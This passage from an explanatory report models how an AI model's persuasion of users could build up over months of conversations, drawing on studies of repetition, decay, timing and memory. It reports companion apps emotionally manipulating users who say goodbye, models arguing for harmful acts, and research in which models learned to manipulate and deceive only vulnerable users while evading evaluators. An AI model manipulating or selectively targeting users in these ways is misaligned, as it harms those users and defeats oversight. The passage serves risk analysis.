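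Fatigue can therefore greatly increase the yearly total without producing an upward trend over months. A per-conversation test of rested people would miss this effect, because their hazard would be 0.01% per attempt, while the average over a day with full overnight recovery is 0.014%. Slower recovery would widen the gap, and a study lasting two or three weeks would detect most of the increase.

### What could make the risk climb for months

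People do fail to recover fully from one day to the next when they sleep too little. In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues restricted healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their lapses of attention increased throughout, and by the end those allowed four hours did about as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. They felt only slightly sleepier as the days went on, so they were poor judges of their own condition. But short nights caused this build-up, not resisting persuasion. An assistant could contribute to it by keeping people up late, which would make them more vulnerable to every persuader, including their relatives.

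No study has similarly demonstrated that the strain of refusing requests carries over from one week to the next. Hofmann and colleagues' finding was about resistance earlier on the same day, and the laboratory studies of persuasion measured effects within a single visit. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht followed students for longer, but they couldn't tell whether temptations wore them down or whether students who were already struggling met more temptations.

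Depletion theory even gives a reason to expect the opposite trend. Baumeister compares self-control to a muscle, which tires during exercise but grows stronger with training. Friese and colleagues mention separate research on whether repeated small doses of depletion improve self-control. If they do, practice at refusing an assistant would lower the hazard over months. However, the evidence for this kind of training is subject to the same doubts about publication bias.

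The risk can also rise through learned resignation, in which people stop resisting because resisting has never made any difference. Unlike fatigue, resignation is a belief about the situation, so sleep would not cure it. The nearest everyday example is online privacy. In a 2015 survey of American adults, Turow, Hennessy and Draper classified 58% as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but believed they had already lost it. The researchers surveyed people only once, so the result doesn't show that years of consent requests produced the resignation. Nobody appears to have followed people who repeatedly refuse a persistent AI to see whether they become resigned in the same way.

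Resignation would also depend on what refusing achieves. Users learn that saying no doesn't work if an assistant raises the same subject again every morning instead of dropping it after one refusal. If the hazard did rise over several months, researchers could separate resignation from general exhaustion by having an unfamiliar persuader make a similar request. Exhausted people should be easier for anyone to persuade, but people resigned to one assistant's demands might still refuse a stranger.

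## How influence builds up and fades between conversations

Someone who refuses an assistant's request may still become slightly more sympathetic to the request. If part of that shift lasts until the next conversation, small shifts can add up over months.

### The model

In the simplest model, each conversation pushes a person's opinion d points towards the AI's position, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. If d is 10 points and r is one half, the shift is 10 points after the first conversation. Five of those points are left when the second begins, which brings the shift to 15. It reaches 17.5 after the third conversation and 18.75 after the fourth. After n conversations:

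total shift = d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ approaches zero and the total levels off at d / (1 − r), which is 20 points in this example. At that level the person loses 10 points between conversations and regains them in the next, so further conversations at the same pace don't raise the total. The ceiling depends heavily on r. If 90% of the shift remained after each gap, the ceiling would be 100 points, and if all of it remained, there would be no ceiling.

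### Two estimates of what survives

Retention is the share of an immediate attitude change that remains at a later date. In the ten-month follow-up of 2,782 people by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, so retention was 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

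If the effect faded by the same proportion every month and 14% of it remained after ten months, r would be 0.14^(1/10), or about 0.82 a month. An assistant that made its case once a month could then build up to about 5.6 times the effect of a single push.

In an earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again only one month after they had discussed British political issues with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another 42%. If r is 0.4 a month, the ceiling is only about 1.7 pushes.

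The two estimates disagree mainly because the effect seems to fade quickly at first and slowly later. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% observed. If it shrank by the same percentage each month and reached 14% after ten months, 82% would remain after one month, about twice what the 2025 follow-up found. The projects also used different AI models, issues and participants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

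A curve that passes through both measurements has to drop sharply and then flatten. In the last row of the table, 55% of each push disappears within a month and the other 45% shrinks by 11% a month.

| How each push fades | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Total after 12 monthly conversations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, to 14% in ten months | 82% | 14% | 5.1 pushes | 5.6 pushes |
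| Steadily, by 60% a month | 40% | 0.01% | 1.7 pushes | 1.7 pushes |
| Quickly, then slowly | 40% | 14% | 3.6 pushes | 4.6 pushes |

A one-month follow-up therefore underestimates the ceiling if the remaining influence fades slowly, and a ten-month follow-up overestimates the total if it misses a steep early loss. Many other curves fit the same two measurements. A power curve, for example, has no ceiling, but its total after a year is only about 3.3 pushes.

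### Pushes that shrink and memories that last

Taken literally, some of these totals are impossible. Adding up 5.6 pushes of 12.9 points each would give 72 points, which is further than most people could move on a scale from 0 to 100. With weekly conversations and the same steady fading, the maximum total would be about 290 points.

The push must therefore shrink as people approach the end of the scale. If each conversation closed about a quarter of the remaining distance to 100, someone who started at 50 would still move 12.9 points in the first conversation. But with monthly conversations, the ceiling would be about 33 points if r is 0.82 and 18 points if r is 0.4. Under a constant push, the ceilings are 72 and 22 points. With a shrinking push, the disagreement over retention would therefore change the ceiling by about 15 points instead of 50.

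By the fifth conversation about the same policy, an assistant may also persuade less because it has few good claims left that the person hasn't heard. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each kind of persuader was.

Retention, by contrast, may rise with repetition. In an older experiment, attitude change lasted better over four weeks in people who had heard a message five times than in people who had heard it once. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people who were repeatedly exposed to manipulative answers from a language model recovered less from their influence, and that some effects on behaviour were still present after a week. This finding is correlational, but if repetition does slow recovery, r rises as the conversations continue and the simple model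 underestimates the build-up.

Retention also depends on what researchers measure. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was as large after 14 days as immediately afterwards, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes a loss of nearly half. If the effect didn't fade at all, each further conversation would add its full effect until people reached the end of the scale.

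*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that, over two weeks, people who had talked with a model that favoured moral rules lost some of their new inclination towards rules, but stayed above their starting point. Those whose model favoured judging acts by their consequences showed no significant loss. Each group had only about 60 people, so this is weak evidence that one kind of moral view lasts longer than the other.

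Some influence may not fade steadily. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe the relative sleeper effect, in which a message from a less credible source has less impact at first than the same message from a credible source, but its impact fades less or not at all. A user who distrusts an assistant could show little change right after a conversation, but nearly as much as a trusting user some weeks later.

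Single-conversation studies rarely help distinguish between these possibilities. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they almost exclusively measure outcomes, such as attitude change, rather than the mental processes behind them, which may determine how long the change lasts.

### Why repeated claims seem truer

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when it adds no new argument. In the illusory truth effect, people rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In the related mere-exposure effect, people come to like things simply because they have encountered them repeatedly.

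Most experiments on illusory truth repeat a statement three times or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times. They showed 57 people obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, the same people rated from 1 to 6 how true those facts and some new ones seemed.

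| Times seen a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

A single showing raised the rating by 0.62, and the next 26 together raised it by another 0.61. The differences beyond nine showings were too small to be statistically significant. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, so each extra showing adds less than the one before. A model in which every repetition adds the same amount would therefore overstate the effect of an assistant that keeps repeating one claim.

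These participants saw all the repetitions in a little over an hour, while an assistant could spread 27 mentions over a month. Hassan and Barber expect spaced repetitions to have a larger effect. However, hardly anyone had an opinion about the facts used, and finding a claim plausible is very different from acting on it.

The illusory truth effect is small on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. The effect was 0.17 for news headlines, and 0.25 in studies that waited more than a week before asking for truth ratings. Across all the studies, Ye and colleagues found no clear decline with delay, although *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that the effect should weaken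 with time because familiarity and ease of processing are greatest for things people have met recently.

### When repetition stops working

The facts in these experiments did not look like attempts to persuade anyone. Repeating an argument is more likely to backfire. In 1979 Cacioppo and Petty published two experiments in which people heard a persuasive message up to five times in succession. Agreement first rose with repetition and then fell, an effect that advertisers call wear-out.

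In the second experiment, 193 students listened through headphones to a case for spending more on their university. According to the summary *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, some heard that the plan wouldn't raise tuition fees and others that it would cost them $70 a quarter. Agreement peaked at three hearings in both cases. Afterwards the students listed what they had thought while listening. Counterarguments became less common with moderate repetition and more common again with further repetition, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. How much of the message the students remembered made almost no difference to whether they agreed.

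Cacioppo and Petty's explanation was that a few hearings give people time to see the merits of a good argument. After that, people get bored or feel reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to their freedom to choose. In a more recent experiment, 845 people saw repeated messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive to people who already favoured their position and less persuasive to those who did not. If the same is true of an AI, repetition would mostly strengthen the views of people who already agree with it.

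The peak comes later for other materials. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable after about ten exposures to an advertisement. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis of mere exposure in which liking rose until about 62 exposures. These studies measured different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the peak may come sooner when people can tell that someone wants something from them.

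Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback that supports this. Participants read an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, in which the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the founder less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim. The two effects partly cancelled out.

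A language model has an advantage over the 1979 recordings because it can make the same case in different words each time. Advertisers have long tried something similar, and Schuman (1990) tested two ways of varying a product's advertisements over a campaign. Varying the wording or the advertisements may delay boredom, but it doesn't hide what the persuader wants.

Claypool and colleagues contrast the 1979 results with work by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who found that familiarity with a message can make people analyse it less closely. An assistant with weak arguments might therefore benefit from repeating them, as long as users don't become annoyed.

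### Warnings that wear off

People can learn to recognise attempts to persuade them without first experiencing many. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

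Without a warning, opinions moved about 8 points in the AI's direction. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. The AI usually argued against a participant's initial view, and people with strong views often give a slightly more moderate answer the second time they are asked. A warning can't prevent this shift, so it may have reduced persuasion itself by more than half.

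If a warning before every conversation halves the shift in opinion each time, it also halves the level at which the total shift stops growing. A single warning that people gradually forget would only delay the build-up, because later conversations would regain their full effect. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after one conversation, so their results don't show how long the protection lasts or whether people start to ignore a warning they see every day.

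Other forms of protection do fade. In psychological inoculation, people practise rejecting weakened versions of misleading arguments before they meet the real ones. Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that a short game based on this idea helped players recognise unreliable news for at least three months when the researchers tested them regularly. In a second experiment without regular tests, the benefit was no longer significant after two months. The tests may have worked as reminders.

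Judging whether a claim is true when first seeing it weakens the illusory truth effect only briefly. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, making this judgment cut the effect to 0.10 standard deviations, but the benefit disappeared after about two days. A user who doubts an assistant's claim on Monday may therefore find it more plausible when it comes up again on Friday.

### Undoing an AI's influence

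Correcting an AI's false claims can lower belief by more than the AI raised it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, and belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

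These corrections came under ideal conditions, because they followed immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had just heard, and included an admission of deception. A person who has heard the same theory from a trusted assistant for six months may be harder to correct, and nothing prompts the assistant to offer a correction. Rebutting false claims also works less well against an AI that misleads with true ones. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

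Participants also trusted AI more after it had misled them. Before the correction, their trust had risen by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whom the AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so an assistant that gains trust with each conversation might become more persuasive over time. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is some evidence that the heaviest users are not the most susceptible.

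### What ratchets up and what drifts back

The effect of persuasion on policy opinions tends to fade, and so does its effect on willingness to give. About four and a half months after the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received another £1 and again chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The donations from the first session were permanent, but the conversation had not created a lasting habit of giving.

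People can become increasingly committed when backing out would mean losing money or pride. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people are more cautious about publicly supporting a theory than about changing their minds. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they argued for it. The share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, so participants didn't risk embarrassment.

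Losing contact with other sources could have the largest effect, because friends, newspapers and rival assistants all help pull an opinion back between conversations. If someone stopped listening to them and r rose from 0.4 to 0.8 a month, the ceiling would rise from 1.7 pushes to 5, even if the AI became no more persuasive. The person would also be less likely to hear a correction. The follow-up surveys did not test this prediction of the model.

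A temporary change of opinion can have permanent effects. For example, a person might sign up for a monthly donation only once their support for a charity has risen by 20 points. If each monthly conversation adds 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated gain lasts until the next one, their support is 12.9 points above its starting level after the first conversation, 18.1 after the second and 20.1 after the third. A test of a single conversation would record a refusal, but in the third month the person signs up, and the payments continue after their enthusiasm has faded.

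## How often, when and how a persistent agent tries

The person in the last example signed up to donate because one assistant made the same case every month. Twelve callers from unrelated charities could also make twelve requests in a year, but none would know what the others had tried. A persistent assistant can decide how often to raise a subject, wait for a good moment and use what it learned from earlier refusals. The evidence that these abilities increase the risk is uneven, and much of it comes from simulated users.

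### How often models attempt persuasion

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents FAR.AI's test of persuasion attempts. A message counts as an attempt if it seems meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not it works. One model is told to argue for a statement, and a second plays a user who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether the first one's latest message was an attempt. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to plainly harmful acts such as torture.

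The judging model agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. It couldn't reliably grade how strong a persuasion attempt was, so the test records only whether the tested model made one.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. The table shows how often models attempted persuasion on two other kinds of topic. It combines the 2025 results with those in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which covers models released in the following months.

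| Model | Plainly harmful acts | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 60% | nearly always |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 30% | nearly always |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 30–35% | nearly always |
| GPT-5.1 | near zero | at most 80–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near zero | at most 80–85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 90% | nearly always |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate of attempted persuasion on harmful acts fell to about 25% when the researchers set it to reason more before answering. The same setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Over about a year, the rate rose and fell sharply across successive versions of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend. A user who keeps the same assistant for a year may therefore face several different attempt rates without noticing.

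Safeguards against helping with harmful acts don't automatically prevent a model from arguing for them. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with 100 harmful acts, it refused every time, but it argued for 59 of the same acts when told to persuade someone else.

These tests cover only persuasion on request, so they are a better guide to an assistant that a company has told to sell something than to one acting on its own initiative. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a misaligned model that builds trust with a user over time to avoid detection.

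They also found that attempts became less common over ten turns of conversation, as models drifted into side topics or flattery. This suggests current models don't pursue a goal very persistently within a single conversation. Drift is less of an obstacle over months if standing instructions restate the goal at the start of every conversation.

### Why a low attempt rate can matter more than low persuasiveness

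If an assistant tries to persuade a user in a fraction a of conversations, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the user's chance of giving way in any one conversation is a × p. Halving either number halves that chance, but in practice attempt rates can differ far more than persuasiveness does.

Suppose one assistant succeeds in 5% of its attempts but tries only once in 500 conversations, while another succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts and tries in every conversation. Over 250 conversations, the cumulative risk of persuasion is about 2.5% with the first and 71% with the second. Yet a test that makes both argue would rate the first as ten times as dangerous.

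Ben Tappin makes a similar argument about mass media in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. The figures for conversation fit this pattern. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI shifted opinions less than three times as far as ordinary online workers did. By comparison, an assistant that tries to persuade in every conversation makes a thousand times as many attempts as one that tries in one conversation out of a thousand.

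A low attempt rate also protects the people who are easiest to persuade. A model that persuades few people on average may still succeed half the time with someone who trusts it completely, but that person is safe from a model that never tries. This protection depends on who receives the attempts. An average rate of 1% could mean that everyone faces two or three attempts a year, or that one user in a hundred faces an attempt in every conversation.

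### Choosing the moment

Suppose that in 5% of moments, perhaps late at night after a quarrel, a person is ten times as likely to give way as usual. Attempts at random moments then have an average hazard of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the usual hazard. Attempts limited to the susceptible moments have 10 times the usual hazard, so they are about 6.9 times as effective as random ones (10 / 1.45).

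If an attempt usually has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, twelve attempts at random moments give a cumulative risk of 1.7%, and twelve well-timed attempts give 11%. An assistant that tried in all 250 conversations in a year would reach about 30%, because its attempts would cover the susceptible moments and all the others. Timing therefore helps most when an agent can't try often, for example because users would notice.

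The figure of 6.9 also assumes that the agent recognises every susceptible moment and never mistakes an ordinary moment for one. If it recognised 80% of susceptible moments and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, about 70% of its attempts would come at ordinary moments, because those are so common. Its attempts would then be about 2.5 times as effective as attempts made at random times.

Some important moments, such as goodbyes, are easy to recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to find them in chat logs. People said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users were the most likely to signal that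 they were about to leave.

The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as the companion claiming to be hurt or hinting that it had something interesting left to say.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
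|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. These are attempt rates in the sense used here, but unlike FAR.AI's, they come from products as sold, which the researchers didn't instruct to persuade anyone. The audit can't show whether the companies designed the replies or the models learned them from training data or took them from character descriptions. Flourish's rate of zero shows that a companion app can work without such replies.

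To test whether such replies have any effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect and enjoyment none of it. In a sample of people who kept writing after the various manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

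The relative increase is large, but people gave up only about a minute and a half. The experiment also didn't compare the same appeal at the end and in the middle of a conversation, so it shows that a program can recognise a goodbye and respond to it effectively, but not that people are easier to persuade then than at other times.

A further experiment with 1,160 people tested whether a longer conversation beforehand made the appeal to curiosity stronger. There was no detectable difference between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15. Appeals to curiosity apparently work without a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues think appeals to guilt might depend on one, and that much longer or more intimate contact could strengthen them. A ten-minute difference is too small to test this.

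### What months of memory could add

Knowing a few facts about a person seems to make an AI only slightly more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, while other models also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

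Other studies disagree on whether personalisation and conversation make AI more persuasive. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* describes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated people. When it had personal details about the participants, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides differed in persuasiveness. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. But Petrova (2026) reports that in experiments by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), neither customised messages nor conversations with a chatbot worked better than a single basic argument.

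The 0.43-point estimate comes from by far the largest of these projects, so it is the best guide to the average effect of a short profile. But a small group could account for that average, for example if personalisation moved 2% of people by an extra 21 or 22 points and had no effect on the rest.

Over months of contact, an assistant with a long memory could also learn how a person responds to different arguments and subjects. A profile might record that someone is 45, cautious and short of money. The assistant could add that this person ignored three arguments about savings but became interested when the subject was their daughter.

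*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records. It sells car insurance to 60 invented customers, each of whom renews at least once a year for more than ten years. Between renewals, a customer may have an accident or a change in income. The system stores past conversations, signs of trust, earlier concessions and which strategies worked. While building up this record, it drafts three replies at each turn, a referee scores them, and the system saves the best one with an explanation of why it suited that customer. The system adds relevant notes to the language model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged.

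The system scored higher for persuasive appeal than versions with other kinds of memory, reaching 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 with two language models. However, language models wrote most of the customers' lines, and no real person decided whether to buy anything. The result shows that software can organise years of experience with a customer, but not that this makes a real customer more likely to buy.

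Learning from refusals alone would also be slow. Suppose an agent has five kinds of argument, one of which has a 2% chance of working on a particular person, while the others each have a 0.1% chance. An agent that always used the best argument would be about four times as likely to succeed on each attempt as one that chose at random. But if the agent tries one argument and the person refuses, the probability that it was the best one falls only from 20% to 19.7%, because even the best argument nearly always fails. To learn faster, the agent would need other signs of progress, such as questions or partial agreement, and it could easily mistake politeness for interest.

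*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with real people. It compared three versions of a chatbot that gave 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had.

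Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. This might matter for persuasion later, since people who reveal more give an assistant more information to use. But the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone of anything specific, and nobody has yet run an experiment that compares months of memory with a short profile and measures whether people give in.

### Volume, speed and arguing back

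The 2026 experiments suggest that AI beats people in a single conversation because it can write more, not because it never needs to rest. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that they became less effective.

To test this explanation, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

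Over months, an agent limited to human speed could still make 37 claims by spreading them over three or four conversations. Nobody has tested whether claims spread over weeks persuade as well as the same claims made within 15 minutes. People would forget some of them, but would also have more time to absorb the rest. A limit on message length might therefore protect people much less over a year than it did in the experiment.

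People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a person making the same case. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded.

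Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI can't change its mind. People said that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. If that belief lasts, an assistant would keep this advantage over a human persuader in every conversation. But the opinions in the example were trivial, and people may argue harder about something important, such as their savings.

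Arguing back may not help much either. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who questioned a language model's answers to check them. The model often defended its suggestions more forcefully, even when those suggestions were wrong. A human salesperson might give up after several objections, but a model can easily produce another page of reasons.

### Learning whom to target

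Developers can train a model on its users' reactions, for example by rewarding replies that receive a thumbs-up. This is meant to make the model more helpful, but it rewards whatever users approve of. If a manipulative reply pleases a few users and annoys the rest, the model earns the most reward by using it only with those few.

Suppose all users approve of an honest reply 60% of the time. The 2% who are susceptible to manipulation approve of a manipulative reply 90% of the time, and the others approve of it 10% of the time. Manipulating everyone would reduce average approval to 11.6%, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users would raise the average from 60% to 60.6%. The gain is tiny, but if the model can tell the two groups apart, training rewards it for treating them differently.

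*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed, using simulated users, that models reliably learned manipulation and deception when these earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training and automatic filtering of the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others.

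An evaluator could easily miss a model that tries to persuade only vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an evaluation includes 20 people chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them is vulnerable. With 100 people, the chance is still 13%. Suppose the model tries in every conversation with a vulnerable user and has a 1% chance of success each time. After 250 conversations with each, it will have persuaded about 92% of the vulnerable users, but only 1.8% of all users.

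The simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real people. Since then, there has been evidence from real users that training on their reactions can affect a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The model flattered users generally, however, so this isn't evidence that such training leads a model to target susceptible people.

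Hackenburg and colleagues used changes in belief as the training signal instead of approval. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. Using personal information as well added less than one further point, so tailoring replies to each person helped little on average.

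A company whose assistant talks to the same people for months would have far more of this data than any experiment, including whether users eventually bought something. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train better persuaders.

### Users who ignore the agent or leave

Every failed attempt gives the user a chance to notice the assistant's aim, and part of an AI's advantage may depend on users not noticing it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to an opposing message when told that it came from an AI, partly because they thought an AI was less intent on persuading them. Users will find that hard to believe of an assistant that brings up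 the same investment every week. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a short warning that a model might try to persuade people roughly halved the model's effect.

People may not immediately notice that an assistant is making false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Over months, however, people can discover that some claims were false, for example when a price rise that an assistant called certain never happens.

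Users who do notice can ignore the assistant, stop using it or switch to a competitor. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read its reply to a goodbye. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 70 after the companion begged them to stay. After the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, the tactic that had kept people talking longest, the average was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. But participants were only stating intentions about an imaginary app, and someone who meets the same tactic every evening may tire of it.

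The cumulative risk would be much lower if even a moderate share of the people who refuse stopped using the assistant. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If no one leaves, 92% of users give way within 250 attempts. If 1% of those who refuse leave after each attempt, the assistant eventually persuades about half of its users. If 10% leave, 10 people give way and 99 leave for every 1,000 attempts, so the assistant eventually persuades only about 9%.

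Good timing also matters more when users can leave. Suppose again that 10% of people leave after each refusal, and that an attempt has a 10% chance of success in the 5% of moments when the user is susceptible and a 1% chance otherwise. An assistant that tries at random moments eventually persuades about 13% of its users. An assistant that recognises susceptible moments perfectly and tries only then persuades about 53%. It also makes so few attempts that a user, or an evaluator reading a few weeks of chat logs, might never see one.

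## Experiments that followed people for weeks

In one eight-week experiment, the assistant waited for users to bring up the subject themselves, which limited how often it could make its case. By the end, their opinions had hardly changed. A few other studies have followed people for about a month, but most measured attachment or judgement instead of persuasion. They mainly help to show whether the conditions for persuasion get better or worse with long contact.

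### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

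Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The group with the unmodified chatbot shows how much opinions changed over the same eight weeks without covert persuasion.

The covert effect is small and hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of the two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.12, though adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow that range. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

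Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The order of events slightly favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, after some of the covert arguments had had weeks to fade. But this can't explain much of the difference between their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. If the effect of the open conversation had faded as much, it would still have been about 0.14, four times that of the covert campaign.

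### A weak argument or a rare one

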